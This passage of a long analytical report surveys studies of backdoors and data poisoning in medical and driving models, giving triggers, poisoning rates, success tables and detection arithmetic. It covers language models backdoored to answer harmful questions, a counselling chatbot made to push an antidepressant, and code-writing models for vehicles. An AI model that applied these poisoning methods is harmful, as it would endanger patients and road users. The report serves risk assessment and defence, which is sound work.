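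Clean training worked much better for Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They planted a phrase that made language models answer harmful questions. With about 90 poisoned examples in a set of 24,500, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training then reduced the success rate to nearly zero in all four models tested. However, the backdoor returned if the attacker had also poisoned some of the preference data. With 0.5% of the refusal examples and no more than 1% of the preference pairs poisoned, the success rate came close to 100%. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean training deactivated the backdoor but did not eliminate it.

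The apparent conflict between the two 2026 studies is probably due in large part to what their backdoors produced, although the two groups also planted them at different stages. Both studies took their preference data from the same collection, which is used to train models to avoid harmful answers. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor produced harmful answers, so the later training worked directly against it, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor produced a computer command, which the data barely covered.

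If so, a hospital should not expect much protection from fine-tuning an X-ray model on its own films. None of those films carries the mark that triggers the backdoor, so they give the model no examples of the correct response to it.

### Is the threat hypothetical?

In all these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors themselves, in models they had trained or altered. None of the studies documents an attack on a working hospital or vehicle system, but none was designed to find one, so they cannot settle whether such an attack has happened.

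The researchers' own statements also support the sceptic's case. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack, because they had not shown that their backdoors would last through realistic later training. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen material into a training set at all, not the number of documents needed. A criminal who wants money from a hospital also has simpler methods, such as encrypting its files and demanding a ransom.

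Some of this is now out of date. Hu and colleagues have since shown that a backdoor planted through poisoned text can survive a full course of later training, at least in small models. Anthropic also describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", since the attacker must commit to the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data and the model. A hospital that can only send queries lacks this advantage because it has neither the data nor the weights, so it must rely on its provider to inspect them.

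The difficulty of access is a better argument, though it is stronger for some of the five routes than for others. Almost anyone can publish a web page, but its author cannot be sure that a developer will collect it, or that what the model learns from it will persist in a medical product. An employee of the company that trains the X-ray model can be much surer of the result, but few people have such a job, and an investigator could list them. The experiments measure what happens once an attacker has access, so they don't provide an estimate of how many people try.

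Defenders of the research reply that people would seldom discover a backdoor even if it existed, so a lack of reports is weak evidence. A little arithmetic shows how far this goes. Let p be the probability, before considering any reports, that a given model has a backdoor, and d the chance that somebody would have found and reported it by now. If there has been no report, the probability becomes:

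- p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 1%. If people would find 90% of backdoors, the absence of a report lowers the probability to about 0.1%. If they would find only 5%, it stays at about 0.95%. These numbers are invented, but the reply is correct that the absence of reports is weak evidence when d is small. The reply doesn't show that p is high, however, so someone who already thought backdoors were very rare can accept it and still think so.

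The value of d also depends on how an attacker uses the backdoor. If hundreds of cars misread the same sticker in one afternoon, investigators would look for a common cause and probably find the sticker. If a model misses disease on one patient's film, the hospital is likely to record an ordinary error, because clean models miss some disease too. If nobody has used the backdoor yet, there is no failure to investigate. A lack of known incidents is therefore fairly good evidence against large-scale attacks on vehicles, provided people have looked for them. It is much weaker evidence against a backdoor aimed at one patient, or one that nobody has triggered yet.

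## Experiments on medical models

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes three forms in which machine learning models reach hospitals: imaging products that read X-rays and CT scans, language models accessed through an interface that draft notes or suggest diagnoses, and "scribes" inside electronic record systems that write up a consultation directly in the patient's record. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell medical AI through their cloud services, and some medical devices receive new software over the air. The paper does not count how many hospitals use each form, so it shows where a backdoor could be but not how many patients it could affect.

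Researchers have planted backdoors in models for all of these kinds of data. The experiments used research models and stored data, never a product in use at a hospital.

### Skin photographs, chest X-rays and tissue slides

Ji, Zhang and Wang (2017), in *Backdoor Attacks against Learning Systems*, tampered with the feature extractor of a skin-cancer system a year before the similar experiment described above. As in that experiment, the trigger was one patient's photograph, and they did not test a new photograph of the same lesion. In each of 200 trials, they picked a photograph of a malignant lesion and tried to make the system classify it as benign. They changed about 4% of the extractor's weights, each by no more than 0.001.

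The attack succeeded 95% of the time when the system's developer trained only the classifier, and about 50% of the time when the developer retrained the whole system. In the second case, changes of up to 0.01 per weight raised success to 100% but affected the system's ordinary accuracy more. With the smaller changes, accuracy stayed within 2.5% of the clean system's. The clean system found 59.8% of malignant lesions, so one more missed cancer would have raised little suspicion.

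The newest imaging study, *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), concerns vision-language models, which match images with text. To classify a chest X-ray, such a model compares it with a short description of each possible diagnosis and picks the closest. Prompt learning replaces part of the description with a list of numbers, called a prompt, and adjusts only those numbers during training. It needs few labelled X-rays, which makes it attractive to hospitals. *BAPLe++* considers a dishonest service provider that receives clean, labelled X-rays from a customer and returns a backdoored prompt. The attack comes from *BAPLe* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers.

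The experiments used 32 training images per class, with 5% of them poisoned. The trigger combined a small patch in one corner with invisible noise over the whole image. Training adjusted the noise and the prompt together. The table gives the results for two models on three sets of chest X-rays.

| Model | Films | Accuracy with a clean prompt | Accuracy with the backdoored prompt | Attack success rate |
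|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | COVID-19 | 82.2% | 81.3% | 99.6% |
| MedCLIP | Pneumonia | 60.3% | 61.0% | 99.5% |
| MedCLIP | Mixed findings | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% |
| BioMedCLIP | COVID-19 | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100% |
| BioMedCLIP | Pneumonia | 58.2% | 63.6% | 99.9% |
| BioMedCLIP | Mixed findings | 35.1% | 36.8% | 99.6% |

On tissue slides, with two other models, the attack succeeded 82% to 98% of the time and changed clean accuracy by at most three percentage points. The clean figures come from the 2024 paper and the backdoored ones from new runs, so small differences between the columns can't be reliably attributed to the attack. The drop from 58.5% to 47.2% is too large to be explained by the separate runs alone, and Khan and colleagues attribute part of it to the attack. A hospital that tested this prompt against a promised accuracy of 58% would have rejected it without learning about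 the backdoor.

Several of these classifiers were too inaccurate to be worth buying, even without a backdoor. The COVID-19 results are the most relevant to a real purchase because those models were more than 80% accurate and the backdoor lowered their accuracy by at most one percentage point. Microsoft's CxrReportGen Premium also used BioMedCLIP's image encoder, but Khan and colleagues put their backdoor in the prompt and left BioMedCLIP unchanged, so their result is not evidence of a fault in Microsoft's product.

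Some models were easier to backdoor than others. A plain patch without the tuned noise succeeded at least 94% of the time on BioMedCLIP but no more than 51% of the time on MedCLIP. When Khan and colleagues moved backdoored prompts between models, those made for MedCLIP worked almost as well on BioMedCLIP, but those made for BioMedCLIP were much less effective on MedCLIP. On one set of tissue slides, the backdoor still worked after the move, but ordinary accuracy fell substantially, which a customer could notice.

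Khan and colleagues also tried a repair, in which the customer learns a new prompt from a few clean images and trains it to differ from the suspect one. On the COVID-19 films, this cut the attack success rate from 99.6% to 5.1% for MedCLIP, but the attack still worked 54.4% of the time for BioMedCLIP. The customer needs access to both the prompt and the model to make the repair, and it has not yet been tested against an attacker who expects it. The researchers added the trigger to image files, so a real attacker would need some way to alter a film before it reached the model.

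### Patient records and gene readings

Unlike photographs, medical records have blank cells, which an attacker can exploit. Intensive care staff cannot measure everything every hour, and in one well-known collection of records about 57% of the cells are empty. Developers fill the gaps with earlier or typical values, then often give the model a second table, called a mask, that marks which values were measured. The mask improves predictions because what staff choose to measure depends partly on how ill the patient is.

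*Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack triggered by a particular pattern of missing values. The models used 17 measurements from the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. The records came from MIMIC-III, a public collection from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers replaced the pattern of missing values in some training records with the trigger pattern, switched the outcome in those records between death and survival, and trained four kinds of model on the resulting data.

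Poisoning 0.4% of the training records was enough to achieve a 98% attack success rate against the simplest model, a linear one. MIMIC-III holds 61,293 hospital stays in total, so the attack required altering fewer than 250 records. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers, which changed the measurements themselves, required poisoning 3% for the same success rate.

About one in nine patients in the test data died, so a model could be right 88% of the time by predicting survival for everyone. Joe and colleagues therefore measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model identifies more of the deaths with fewer false alarms. Random guessing would score 0.115. With 2% of the training data poisoned, the trigger lowered the score by up to 0.45 and left every model below random guessing. On records without the trigger, the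 score fell by about 0.01 on average.

The researchers also tried to restrict the attack to patients who weighed more than 80 kg. At first the trigger affected lighter patients too. The attack became more selective after they added lighter patients with the same pattern of gaps but correct outcomes, although two of the four models still resisted it in one version of the test. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a backdoor that harms one group of patients, and it required more control over the data than the basic attack did.

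Joe and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the developer does not give the model a mask. All the records came from one hospital. The researchers argue that people would be unlikely to spot the altered records, but their evidence is a mathematical measure of how similar the artificial gaps are to real ones. They did not ask anyone who works with patient records to look for the trigger.

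Models that read gene activity are further from clinical use. Feng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling potential threats*, attacked three pretrained models that identify a cell's type from its gene activity. For two models, the trigger erased low readings and slightly changed the rest. The third model uses the rank order of the genes, so it needed a different trigger.

| Model | Accuracy without a backdoor | Accuracy with a backdoor | Attack success rate |
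|---|---|---|---|
| scGPT | 96.8% | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| GeneFormer | 86.2% | 85.7% | 100% |
| scBERT | 96.6% | 96.8% | 100% |

The scGPT and scBERT attacks poisoned 5% of the training cells, a large share for an outsider to contribute unnoticed. Biologists use these models for research, and a mislabelled cell would affect a patient only after several more steps. Feng and colleagues changed data files, so they have not shown that anyone could produce the trigger in a physical sample.

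### Conversations and medical text

Most of these attacks require someone to add the trigger to the patient's data. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Shang and Zhang, 2026) removed that requirement by using a phrase of extreme despair as the trigger, which a patient might well type to a counselling chatbot. The backdoored chatbot responded by recommending a particular antidepressant. A drug company's agent could profit from such a backdoor without contacting a patient.

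Xia and colleagues imagined two attackers who contribute a few hundred practice conversations to a training collection, one playing the patient and the other the counsellor. They fine-tuned two open language models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2, on collections of 4,759 and 2,382 Chinese counselling dialogues. They used LoRA, the method Microsoft also offers for adapting its X-ray model. The table shows the range of success across the four combinations of model and collection.

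| Poisoned dialogues added | Share of all dialogues, larger and smaller collection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% and 4% | 8–19% |
| 200 | 4% and 8% | 44–69% |
| 300 | 6% and 11% | 57–81% |
| 400 | 8% and 14% | 78–87% |
| 500 | 10% and 17% | 82–92% |

Xia and colleagues report a poisoning rate below 0.6%, which they calculate by dividing the number of poisoned replies by the number of exchanges in all the dialogues. For a curator who accepts or rejects whole dialogues, the relevant figure is the share of dialogues that are poisoned, shown in the table. One dialogue in ten is a lot for two contributors to supply, yet the filters the researchers tested let nearly all the poisoned dialogues through.

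In ordinary conversations, the backdoored chatbots named an antidepressant less than 0.5% of the time, and their scores for empathy and counselling technique hardly changed. Clean models never named one, even in test conversations containing the trigger. In a slower version of the attack, the chatbot comforted the user in its first reply, raised treatment in the second, and named a drug in the third. With 500 poisoned dialogues in the training data, it completed all three steps 57% to 66% of the time.

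Other language models judged both the attacks and the quality of the counselling, and people checked a sample of the attack judgments. One of the judges, GPT-4o, had also helped write the poisoned dialogues, so it may have favoured replies in its own style. No patients took part, and the study does not show whether anyone would act on the recommendation.

Poisoned text can also make a medical model unsafe without any trigger. A 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* examined false medical claims in the training data of language models. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) reports the study's finding that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens in a set of 100 billion, can make a model spread dangerous medical errors. The corrupted models still passed the standard benchmarks.

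This resembles a backdoor in that ordinary tests miss it, but the attacker has much less control. Any patient or doctor who asks about the affected subject may get the false answer, and the attacker cannot switch it on for one person. An auditor can also find false claims about a particular drug without knowing any secret, by asking about that drug and checking the answers against a reliable reference. In contrast, an auditor could ask a counselling chatbot hundreds of questions about antidepressants and still miss Xia and colleagues' backdoor if none of the questions contained the trigger phrase.

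### Do 100 to 500 samples suffice?

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model whatever the size of its training set, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. They performed no experiments of their own. They also devised eight scenarios of attacks on hospitals, which they state are not documented incidents.

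| Imagined target | Assumed poisoning | Estimated time to detection | Their confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | 250–300 of a million images | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model that advises on medicines | 100–200 examples among 1,000–5,000 | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | Fake feedback, no number given | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Cancer classifier that several hospitals train together | One dishonest hospital among 20–50 | Over a year | Medium |
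| Models that learn from AI-written notes | 200–500 fake patients over 12–18 months | Over a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | 500–1,000 of more than 100,000 records | 3–5 years | Low |
| Intensive-care triage in a crisis | 300–500 records | Over a year | Low |
| Pretrained model from a vendor | 1,000–2,000 samples | Over a year | Medium |

None of the eight scenarios is rated "high", which Abtahi and colleagues reserve for those directly supported by experiments relevant to healthcare. "Medium" means that the support comes from similar studies in other fields. Part of the support for the vendor scenario is the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders tampered with a software company's product before it went out to thousands of organisations. The attack shows that such a supply chain can be compromised, but it did not involve a model. The organ, triage and scheduling scenarios describe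 a lasting bias in the model's decisions, with no trigger that an attacker could use at will.

The evidence for the figure of 100 to 500 has the same weakness. Abtahi and colleagues support it with five studies, all general work on image classifiers or language models. One of these, the poisoning-count study by Souly and colleagues, covered only text and found that 100 documents were too few. The summary table by Abtahi and colleagues lists some results under clinical uses such as "clinical documentation and diagnosis", but the row with that label gives standard language datasets as the experimental data. The row on vision transformers, a type of image model introduced in 2020, cites a 2018 paper. The table also refers to further studies in a supplement, which may support these rows, but the main references do not.

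Their explanation is that if training passes over the data three to five times, the model encounters the trigger in 250 poisoned samples 750 to 1,250 times, however many clean samples there are. This is a sensible reason to expect the number of poisoned samples to matter more than their percentage, but it does not explain why the necessary number should be the same for an X-ray classifier, a chatbot and a scheduling program.

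The medical experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs varies between models. Khan and colleagues poisoned 5% of the 32 images for each diagnosis, or fewer than two images, and their attack nearly always worked. However, they assumed an attacker who ran the training and could tune the trigger to the model, and an employee who slips altered images into an archive can do neither. Joe and colleagues needed fewer than 250 poisoned records to attack a linear model. Xia and colleagues' attack mostly failed with 100 poisoned dialogues and became reliable only with about 400.

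Xia and colleagues' chatbot experiment also fairly closely tests Abtahi and colleagues' second scenario, in which a language model learns to recommend certain medicines after a subtle cue. The scenario assumes 100 to 200 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 to 5,000. Xia and colleagues' success rates ranged from 8% to 69% with that many poisoned dialogues in collections of about that size. The comparison is imperfect because the scenario involves poisoned human ratings of the model's answers, while the experiment used poisoned example conversations. The results still suggest that the scenario is possible, but that its assumptions are too favorable to the attacker.

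The claim that dataset size makes no difference remains untested for medical models. None of the medical experiments compared the effect of the same number of poisoned images among, say, 10,000 clean ones and among a million. Xia and colleagues' two collections differ only about twofold in the number of dialogues and contain similar amounts of conversation. A hospital should therefore not assume that a large training set protects it, but it also has no good reason to assume that 100 poisoned samples are enough for an attack, or that 500 are the most an attacker would need.

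### How long a hospital might take to notice

Abtahi and colleagues' estimates of detection time, which they describe as expert judgments, vary. They give 6 to 12 months as common in the summary, 6 to 24 months in the results, and "often 12-24+ months" in the conclusion. They also argue that privacy law slows detection because hospitals hesitate to compare records across many patients, but concede that American and European law both permit such analysis for legitimate security purposes.

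Some arithmetic shows what the delay depends on. Suppose a hospital network sends 100,000 scans to a service in a year, and a backdoor causes 100 false "clear" reports. Overall accuracy falls by at most

- 100 / 100,000 = 0.1 percentage points

The actual fall is slightly smaller because even a clean model would have misread a few of those 100 scans. The next table compares this fall with the variation that chance alone would produce. It assumes that 10,000 of the scans show disease, that the model normally classifies 95% of all scans and 94% of diseased ones correctly, and that every true diagnosis is eventually known.

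| What the hospital tracks | Number of scans | Largest fall (percentage points) | Chance variation, one standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all scans | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Share of diseased scans flagged | 10,000 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy in one patient group that includes all 100 errors | 1,000 | 10 | 0.7 |

Overall accuracy is nearly useless here, since a fall of one and a half standard errors happens fairly often by chance. The share of diseased scans that the model flags is much more informative, because all the errors are missed disease and the 90,000 healthy scans no longer dilute them. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall of four standard errors, although a new scanner or a change in the mix of patients could. Tracking one group works best, but only if the hospital happens to choose the group in which the errors occur. If it tracks hundreds of groups,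 some will look alarming by chance.

The assumption about true diagnoses is optimistic. If a radiologist notices the mistake, the patient is safe and the hospital has a record of it, but if the radiologist accepts the false report, the hospital counts the scan as correct until the disease becomes apparent some other way, perhaps years later.

If the hospital instead asked a second radiologist to recheck a random 2% of scans, the recheck would include about two of the 100 triggered errors, with a 13% chance of including none. It would also cover only about 200 diseased scans a year. Collecting the roughly 2,250 needed for a fall of one percentage point to reach two standard errors would take more than eleven years.

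Complete follow-up could therefore reveal this backdoor within a year, while a small random recheck might not reveal it during the life of the product. Abtahi and colleagues' range of months to years is plausible for a backdoor that causes many errors, but a hospital cannot apply it without knowing how many of its scans are checked and how often the attacker uses the backdoor.

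## Experiments on driving models

The models that find lanes, road signs and pedestrians usually run on a computer in the car, because a distant server would respond too slowly and a mobile connection is too unreliable. At 100 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second. A vehicle maker that buys such a model "as a service" generally gets a closed component that takes in camera frames and returns lane positions or a list of objects. The supplier sends new versions remotely.

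The weights are then physically inside the maker's product. But if the supplier encrypts them or the contract forbids inspection, the maker has only black-box access, as a hospital does. Its advantage over the hospital is that it can run the component on a test bench as often as it likes, and the model stays the same until someone installs an update.

Models in the cloud do slower work, such as answering voice requests, building maps and labelling recorded footage. Labelling can still affect driving, because the labels train the next on-board model. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) notes that developers commonly pay outside companies to label their data, and it assumes that the attacker is a dishonest labelling company. A backdoored labelling model could do the same damage without anyone at the labelling company knowing.

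The experiments below measured what backdoored driving models do. They did not measure how many production cars use each arrangement.

### Road signs and lane markings

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the example of a stop sign with a yellow sticker in *BadNets*. They used 8,612 images of American road signs to train a detector to recognize stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The backdoored detectors classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs.

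The backdoored detectors' average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the clean detector. But in the bomb version, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each class separately might have rejected that model.

Gu and colleagues pasted the triggers into image files and did not use a vehicle. Their only physical test was one photograph of a stop sign near their office with a real sticky note on it. The detector classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

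They also retrained part of a backdoored detector on Swedish signs, as a customer in Sweden might. The new model correctly classified 61.6% of signs with the trigger, compared with 70.2% for a model built from a clean detector. When the attacker had strengthened the backdoor before retraining, accuracy on signs with the trigger fell to 45.1%, and accuracy on clean signs fell by about four percentage points.

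A lane detector outputs lines and has no single label for an attacker to change, so Han and colleagues measured the angle between the true and predicted lane directions. Their trigger was a pair of traffic cones in an unusual arrangement, and they tested four models on TuSimple, a public set of highway images. On clean images, the backdoored models were off by 0.5° to 2.7° on average, about the same as clean models. With the cones in the picture, they were off by 18.5° to 25.7°. A car that followed a 20° error for 20 metres would end up about 7 metres, or two lane widths, to one side.

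Poisoning 20 of the 3,626 training images caused average errors of 16° to 25°, and poisoning 100 increased the errors only slightly. In a second version of the attack, each poisoned image matched its label when a person looked at it, but became a different road scene when the training software shrank it. This version caused errors of 21° to 35°.

Han and colleagues then tested the attack on two real unmanned vehicles, one of them running Baidu's Apollo driving software. The other vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees. They report no success rate for these runs, so the crash shows that the attack can work on a moving vehicle but not how reliably.

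Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), a team that includes researchers from the Chinese carmaker Changan, published a more recent study, *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*. They used an image generator to paint a small patch of mud onto the road in 10% of the training images, and assumed that the attacker knew which type of model the developer would train. The backdoor made the detected lanes vanish, shift sideways or rotate. The table shows results averaged over these three aims, though rotation was tested only on city streets.

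| Lane model | City: clean accuracy without and with the backdoor | City: attack success rate | Highway: clean accuracy without and with the backdoor | Highway: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 75.0%, 74.2% | 76.4% | 96.8%, 95.7% | 90.8% |
| ADNet | 85.5%, 82.4% | 66.5% | 96.9%, 96.6% | 80.7% |
| SCNN | 69.8%, 68.8% | 70.7% | 93.8%, 92.3% | 93.5% |
| RESA | 79.0%, 77.4% | 73.4% | 96.8%, 96.7% | 95.4% |

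For shifted and rotated lanes, the success rate is the share of points along the lanes that landed where the attacker wanted them, so a rate of 75% does not mean that three out of four cars would leave their lane.

The physical test used 100 photographs of real traffic cones, taken on four closed roads by day and night. The sideways-shift attack on LaneATT succeeded at a rate of 57%. The same attack had reached 74% with mud as the trigger in digital city images. Because the triggers differ, the gap is only a rough measure of how much less effective the attack is in the physical world. Retraining the model on clean data for 50 passes lowered the 74% rate only to 64%.

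### Laser scans

Many self-driving systems also use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. A detector then draws a three-dimensional box around each car, pedestrian or cyclist.

In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) used a reflective plate in a car's rear window as the trigger. It looked like a "Baby on Board" sign, so it would attract no attention in traffic. They poisoned 15% of the training scans in KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, and gave those scans false labels. The backdoor was meant to make the detector draw a much smaller box around the car or, in another version, no box at all.

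In tests on about 500 new recordings of a real car with a real plate, the shrinking version had success rates of 90% to 94% against three LiDAR detectors and 96% against a model that combined LiDAR with a camera. Earlier attacks, adapted to use the same kind of sign, reached only 34% to 50% against the three LiDAR detectors. On clean data, the LiDAR detectors scored about 90% for mean average precision, a measure that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

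A second sensor therefore does not necessarily protect a model that combines data from both sensors. *BadFusion* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes an attack on such a model through the camera instead, with a sticker on another vehicle as the trigger.

Parsons and Li (2026), in *Mirage*, object that attacks like these assume an attacker with too much power. They argue that companies review labels from outside and tightly control their own, so a realistic attacker can change the scene but not the label. Han and colleagues' example of a dishonest labelling company partly answers this objection, since such a company would supply both the labels and the first check on them. The strength of the objection depends on how carefully the developer reviews purchased labels.

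Parsons and Li's own attack leaves every label correct. The attacker would place an object on some cars where data-collection vehicles would record it, so that the detector learns to treat the object as part of a car. If the object later appears beside a pedestrian or cyclist, the detector should report a car there. Parsons and Li added the object's laser points to 16 of 3,260 KITTI training scans (0.5%). For comparison, they repeated the attack with a random cluster of points of the same size.

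| Trigger | Pedestrians reported as cars | Cyclists reported as cars | Missed, with no car reported (average) | Precision score on clean scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed object | 63% | 83% | 26% | 57.5 |
| Random cluster | 29% | 55% | 58% | 55.9 |

The clean detector scored 63.6, so the designed object lowered the score by 6.1 points, a larger loss than in most of the medical experiments.

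Each trigger made its detector miss nearly every pedestrian and cyclist. The design of the trigger object mainly affected whether the detector falsely reported a car in the person's place. A thousand extra laser points may hide a person even without a backdoor, and this comparison can't separate that effect from the backdoor's because both detectors were trained with their triggers.

The attack also transferred poorly to a different type of detector. Even when Parsons and Li poisoned 10% of the scans and relaxed the test for success, the random cluster did better than the designed object, 56.5% to 47.5%. The designed object did better only when they counted confident detections alone. All the results come from altered scan files and a single training run per detector, and Parsons and Li leave open whether the attack would work with a physical object. It is also unclear whether an attacker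 would need to poison 16 or about 5,000 of a commercial developer's million scans.

### Models that predict, describe and plan

A driving system also has to predict where other road users will go. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) finds that standard performance measures do not reveal a backdoor in a trajectory prediction model, and recommends inspecting the training data by hand. Inspection is harder if the attacker has disguised the poisoned examples. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) reports that realistic-looking triggers worked on common benchmark data and that existing defences did little against them.

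Newer systems predict the future as video. *BadDreamer* (2026) targets a "world model", which receives a few frames of a drive and generates the frames that should follow. The trigger is an oncoming delivery rider in yellow. In each poisoned training clip, the rider appears in the first four frames, but the next four show the original street without the rider. The model learns to continue the scene as if the rider did not exist. Each predicted frame looks like an ordinary street, so a person checking for strange images would find none. Any danger to the rider depends on how much the car relies on the prediction while the rider is still visible to its cameras.

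A trigger can also be a movement. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes a backdoor in a model that learned from recorded data to drive simulated cars. The backdoor activates when one or more nearby vehicles drive in a particular pattern. The researchers also trained the model on patterns that almost match the trigger, so that it would ignore them. Inspecting single frames would not reveal the trigger, because every vehicle in them looks normal.

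Among driving models, vision-language models that answer in words are the most similar to the services that hospitals buy. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) assumes that the attacker is the third-party provider of such a model. In its example, the model tells the car to accelerate when a football appears in the street, where children may be playing. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses graffiti and cross-language text as triggers. It reports an average attack success rate of 90% with 2.5% of the training data poisoned, and no false activations. A passer-by could paint the graffiti, but the text has to come through whatever sends the model its questions.

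*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on language models that write short programs for robots and vehicles. The attacker adds a few poisoned examples to the model's prompt without changing its weights. The model then writes a defective program when a request contains certain words, and the defect takes effect when the vehicle's camera detects a certain object. Most of the experiments covered robot planning, robot manipulation and visual reasoning, but the paper also reports a successful attack on real self-driving vehicles. Unlike a backdoor in the weights, the defect is in code that an engineer could read before the vehicle runs it.

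### What a trigger has to survive on the road

A trigger on a road changes in apparent size, angle and brightness as the car approaches, whereas a trigger in an image file keeps the values the attacker gave it.

Distance affects LiDAR especially. In Chaturvedi and colleagues' simulation, a flat sign of width w and height h at distance d returns about

- (s·w/d) × (s·h/d) = s²wh/d² points

where s depends on the sensor. A sign that returns 160 points at 10 metres therefore returns about 10 at 40 metres, and a detector that learned the trigger from nearby cars may not respond to it until the car is close. When the researchers left out this adjustment for distance, success on the three LiDAR detectors fell from 90–94% to 80–86%. Leaving out their model of how the surface reflects at different angles lowered it to 53–84%. For the combined LiDAR and camera model, though, giving the trigger random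 brightness worked nearly as well as the detailed physics, with 92% against 96%.

Light and weather affect cameras more. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, argue that earlier lane attacks were weak on real roads because they ignored changes in viewpoint, weather and lighting. They designed a trigger with no fixed shape, so mud spots of many shapes, on the road or on the lens, could activate the backdoor. When Liao and colleagues added artificial rain, blur and obstructions to their photographs of cones, the attack's success rate fell from 57% to between 45% and 49%.

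Making a trigger robust tends to make it less secret. If mud of almost any shape activates a backdoor, some of the mud that tractors leave behind will activate it too. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that paper versions of their "Baby on Board" sign still had success rates of 46% to 51%. If shop-bought signs had a similar effect, parents would keep setting off the backdoor by accident, and the supplier would start to receive complaints involving cars with these signs. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing an arrangement of cones that they could not find in common traffic datasets.

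The trigger must also work in successive frames, because driving software usually tracks objects over time and does not react to every momentary change. Suppose a trigger fools the model in 60% of frames, and the software accepts a change only after five wrong frames in a row. If the frames were independent, the chance for any particular five would be

- 0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

If a car has the trigger in view for three seconds at 20 frames a second, the attacker gets 60 frames, and the chance of at least five successful frames in a row is about 89%. Real frames are not independent, since a trigger that fails at one distance will probably fail in the next frame too. Even so, the calculation shows why a modest success rate on single photographs should not reassure a vehicle maker, and why the time the trigger stays in view matters.

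### From a wrong output to a wrong manoeuvre

A car that misreads a stop sign may still stop at the junction, because its map records the sign or there is a stationary vehicle ahead. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that many camera-based systems predict a series of points for the car to pass through, and a separate controller turns those points into steering and acceleration. The system repeats this continually, so a single bad prediction may be replaced before the car has moved far. Separate sensors and fallback controls can also intervene.

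Most of the backdoor experiments stopped before this stage, as did the model-reuse study that measured errors in a predicted steering angle.

| Experiment | What the researchers tested | Did the output control a vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Image files and one photograph | No |
| Han and colleagues | Image files, then two unmanned vehicles | Yes, with no success rate |
| Liao and colleagues | Image files and 100 photographs | No |
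| Chaturvedi and colleagues | About 500 recordings of a real trigger | No |
| Parsons and Li | Altered scan files | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Robot tasks, then real vehicles running code written by a language model | Yes, in a demonstration |

Two studies of other attacks help fill the gap. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), two simulated cars shared what their sensors detected, and one sent false positions, off by no more than half a metre. The receiving car ran a full driving system, with detection, tracking, prediction and cruise control. It braked without cause on nine of the twelve roads where it had previously cruised normally, and lost about half its speed within a second. In the worst case of another scenario, it was still moving at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before a collision.

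The false data did not come from a backdoor, but a backdoor that shifted objects by similar amounts would give the tracking and prediction software much the same input. Small, consistent errors can therefore pass through a whole driving system, although they did not on the other three roads.

Sun and colleagues wanted to redirect a car to a different destination without a crash. An attacking vehicle with a screen on its rear drove in front of the car, observed how the car responded and changed the picture accordingly. In simulation, this worked on 34 of 39 routes. The researchers argue that the influence must last through many rounds of planning, or the car may return to its route. A sticker on a sign is in view for only a few seconds, so a backdoor that relies on one is better suited to causing a single error at a dangerous place than to controlling a journey.

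The damage also depends on the type of error. If a detector reports a car in place of a pedestrian, the driving system will probably still try to avoid a collision, though it may mispredict how the pedestrian will move. If the detector reports nothing, the system has no object to avoid. Parsons and Li count the first error as a successful attack and the second as a lesser disruption, but the second is probably more dangerous to the pedestrian.

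### How the risk differs from medicine

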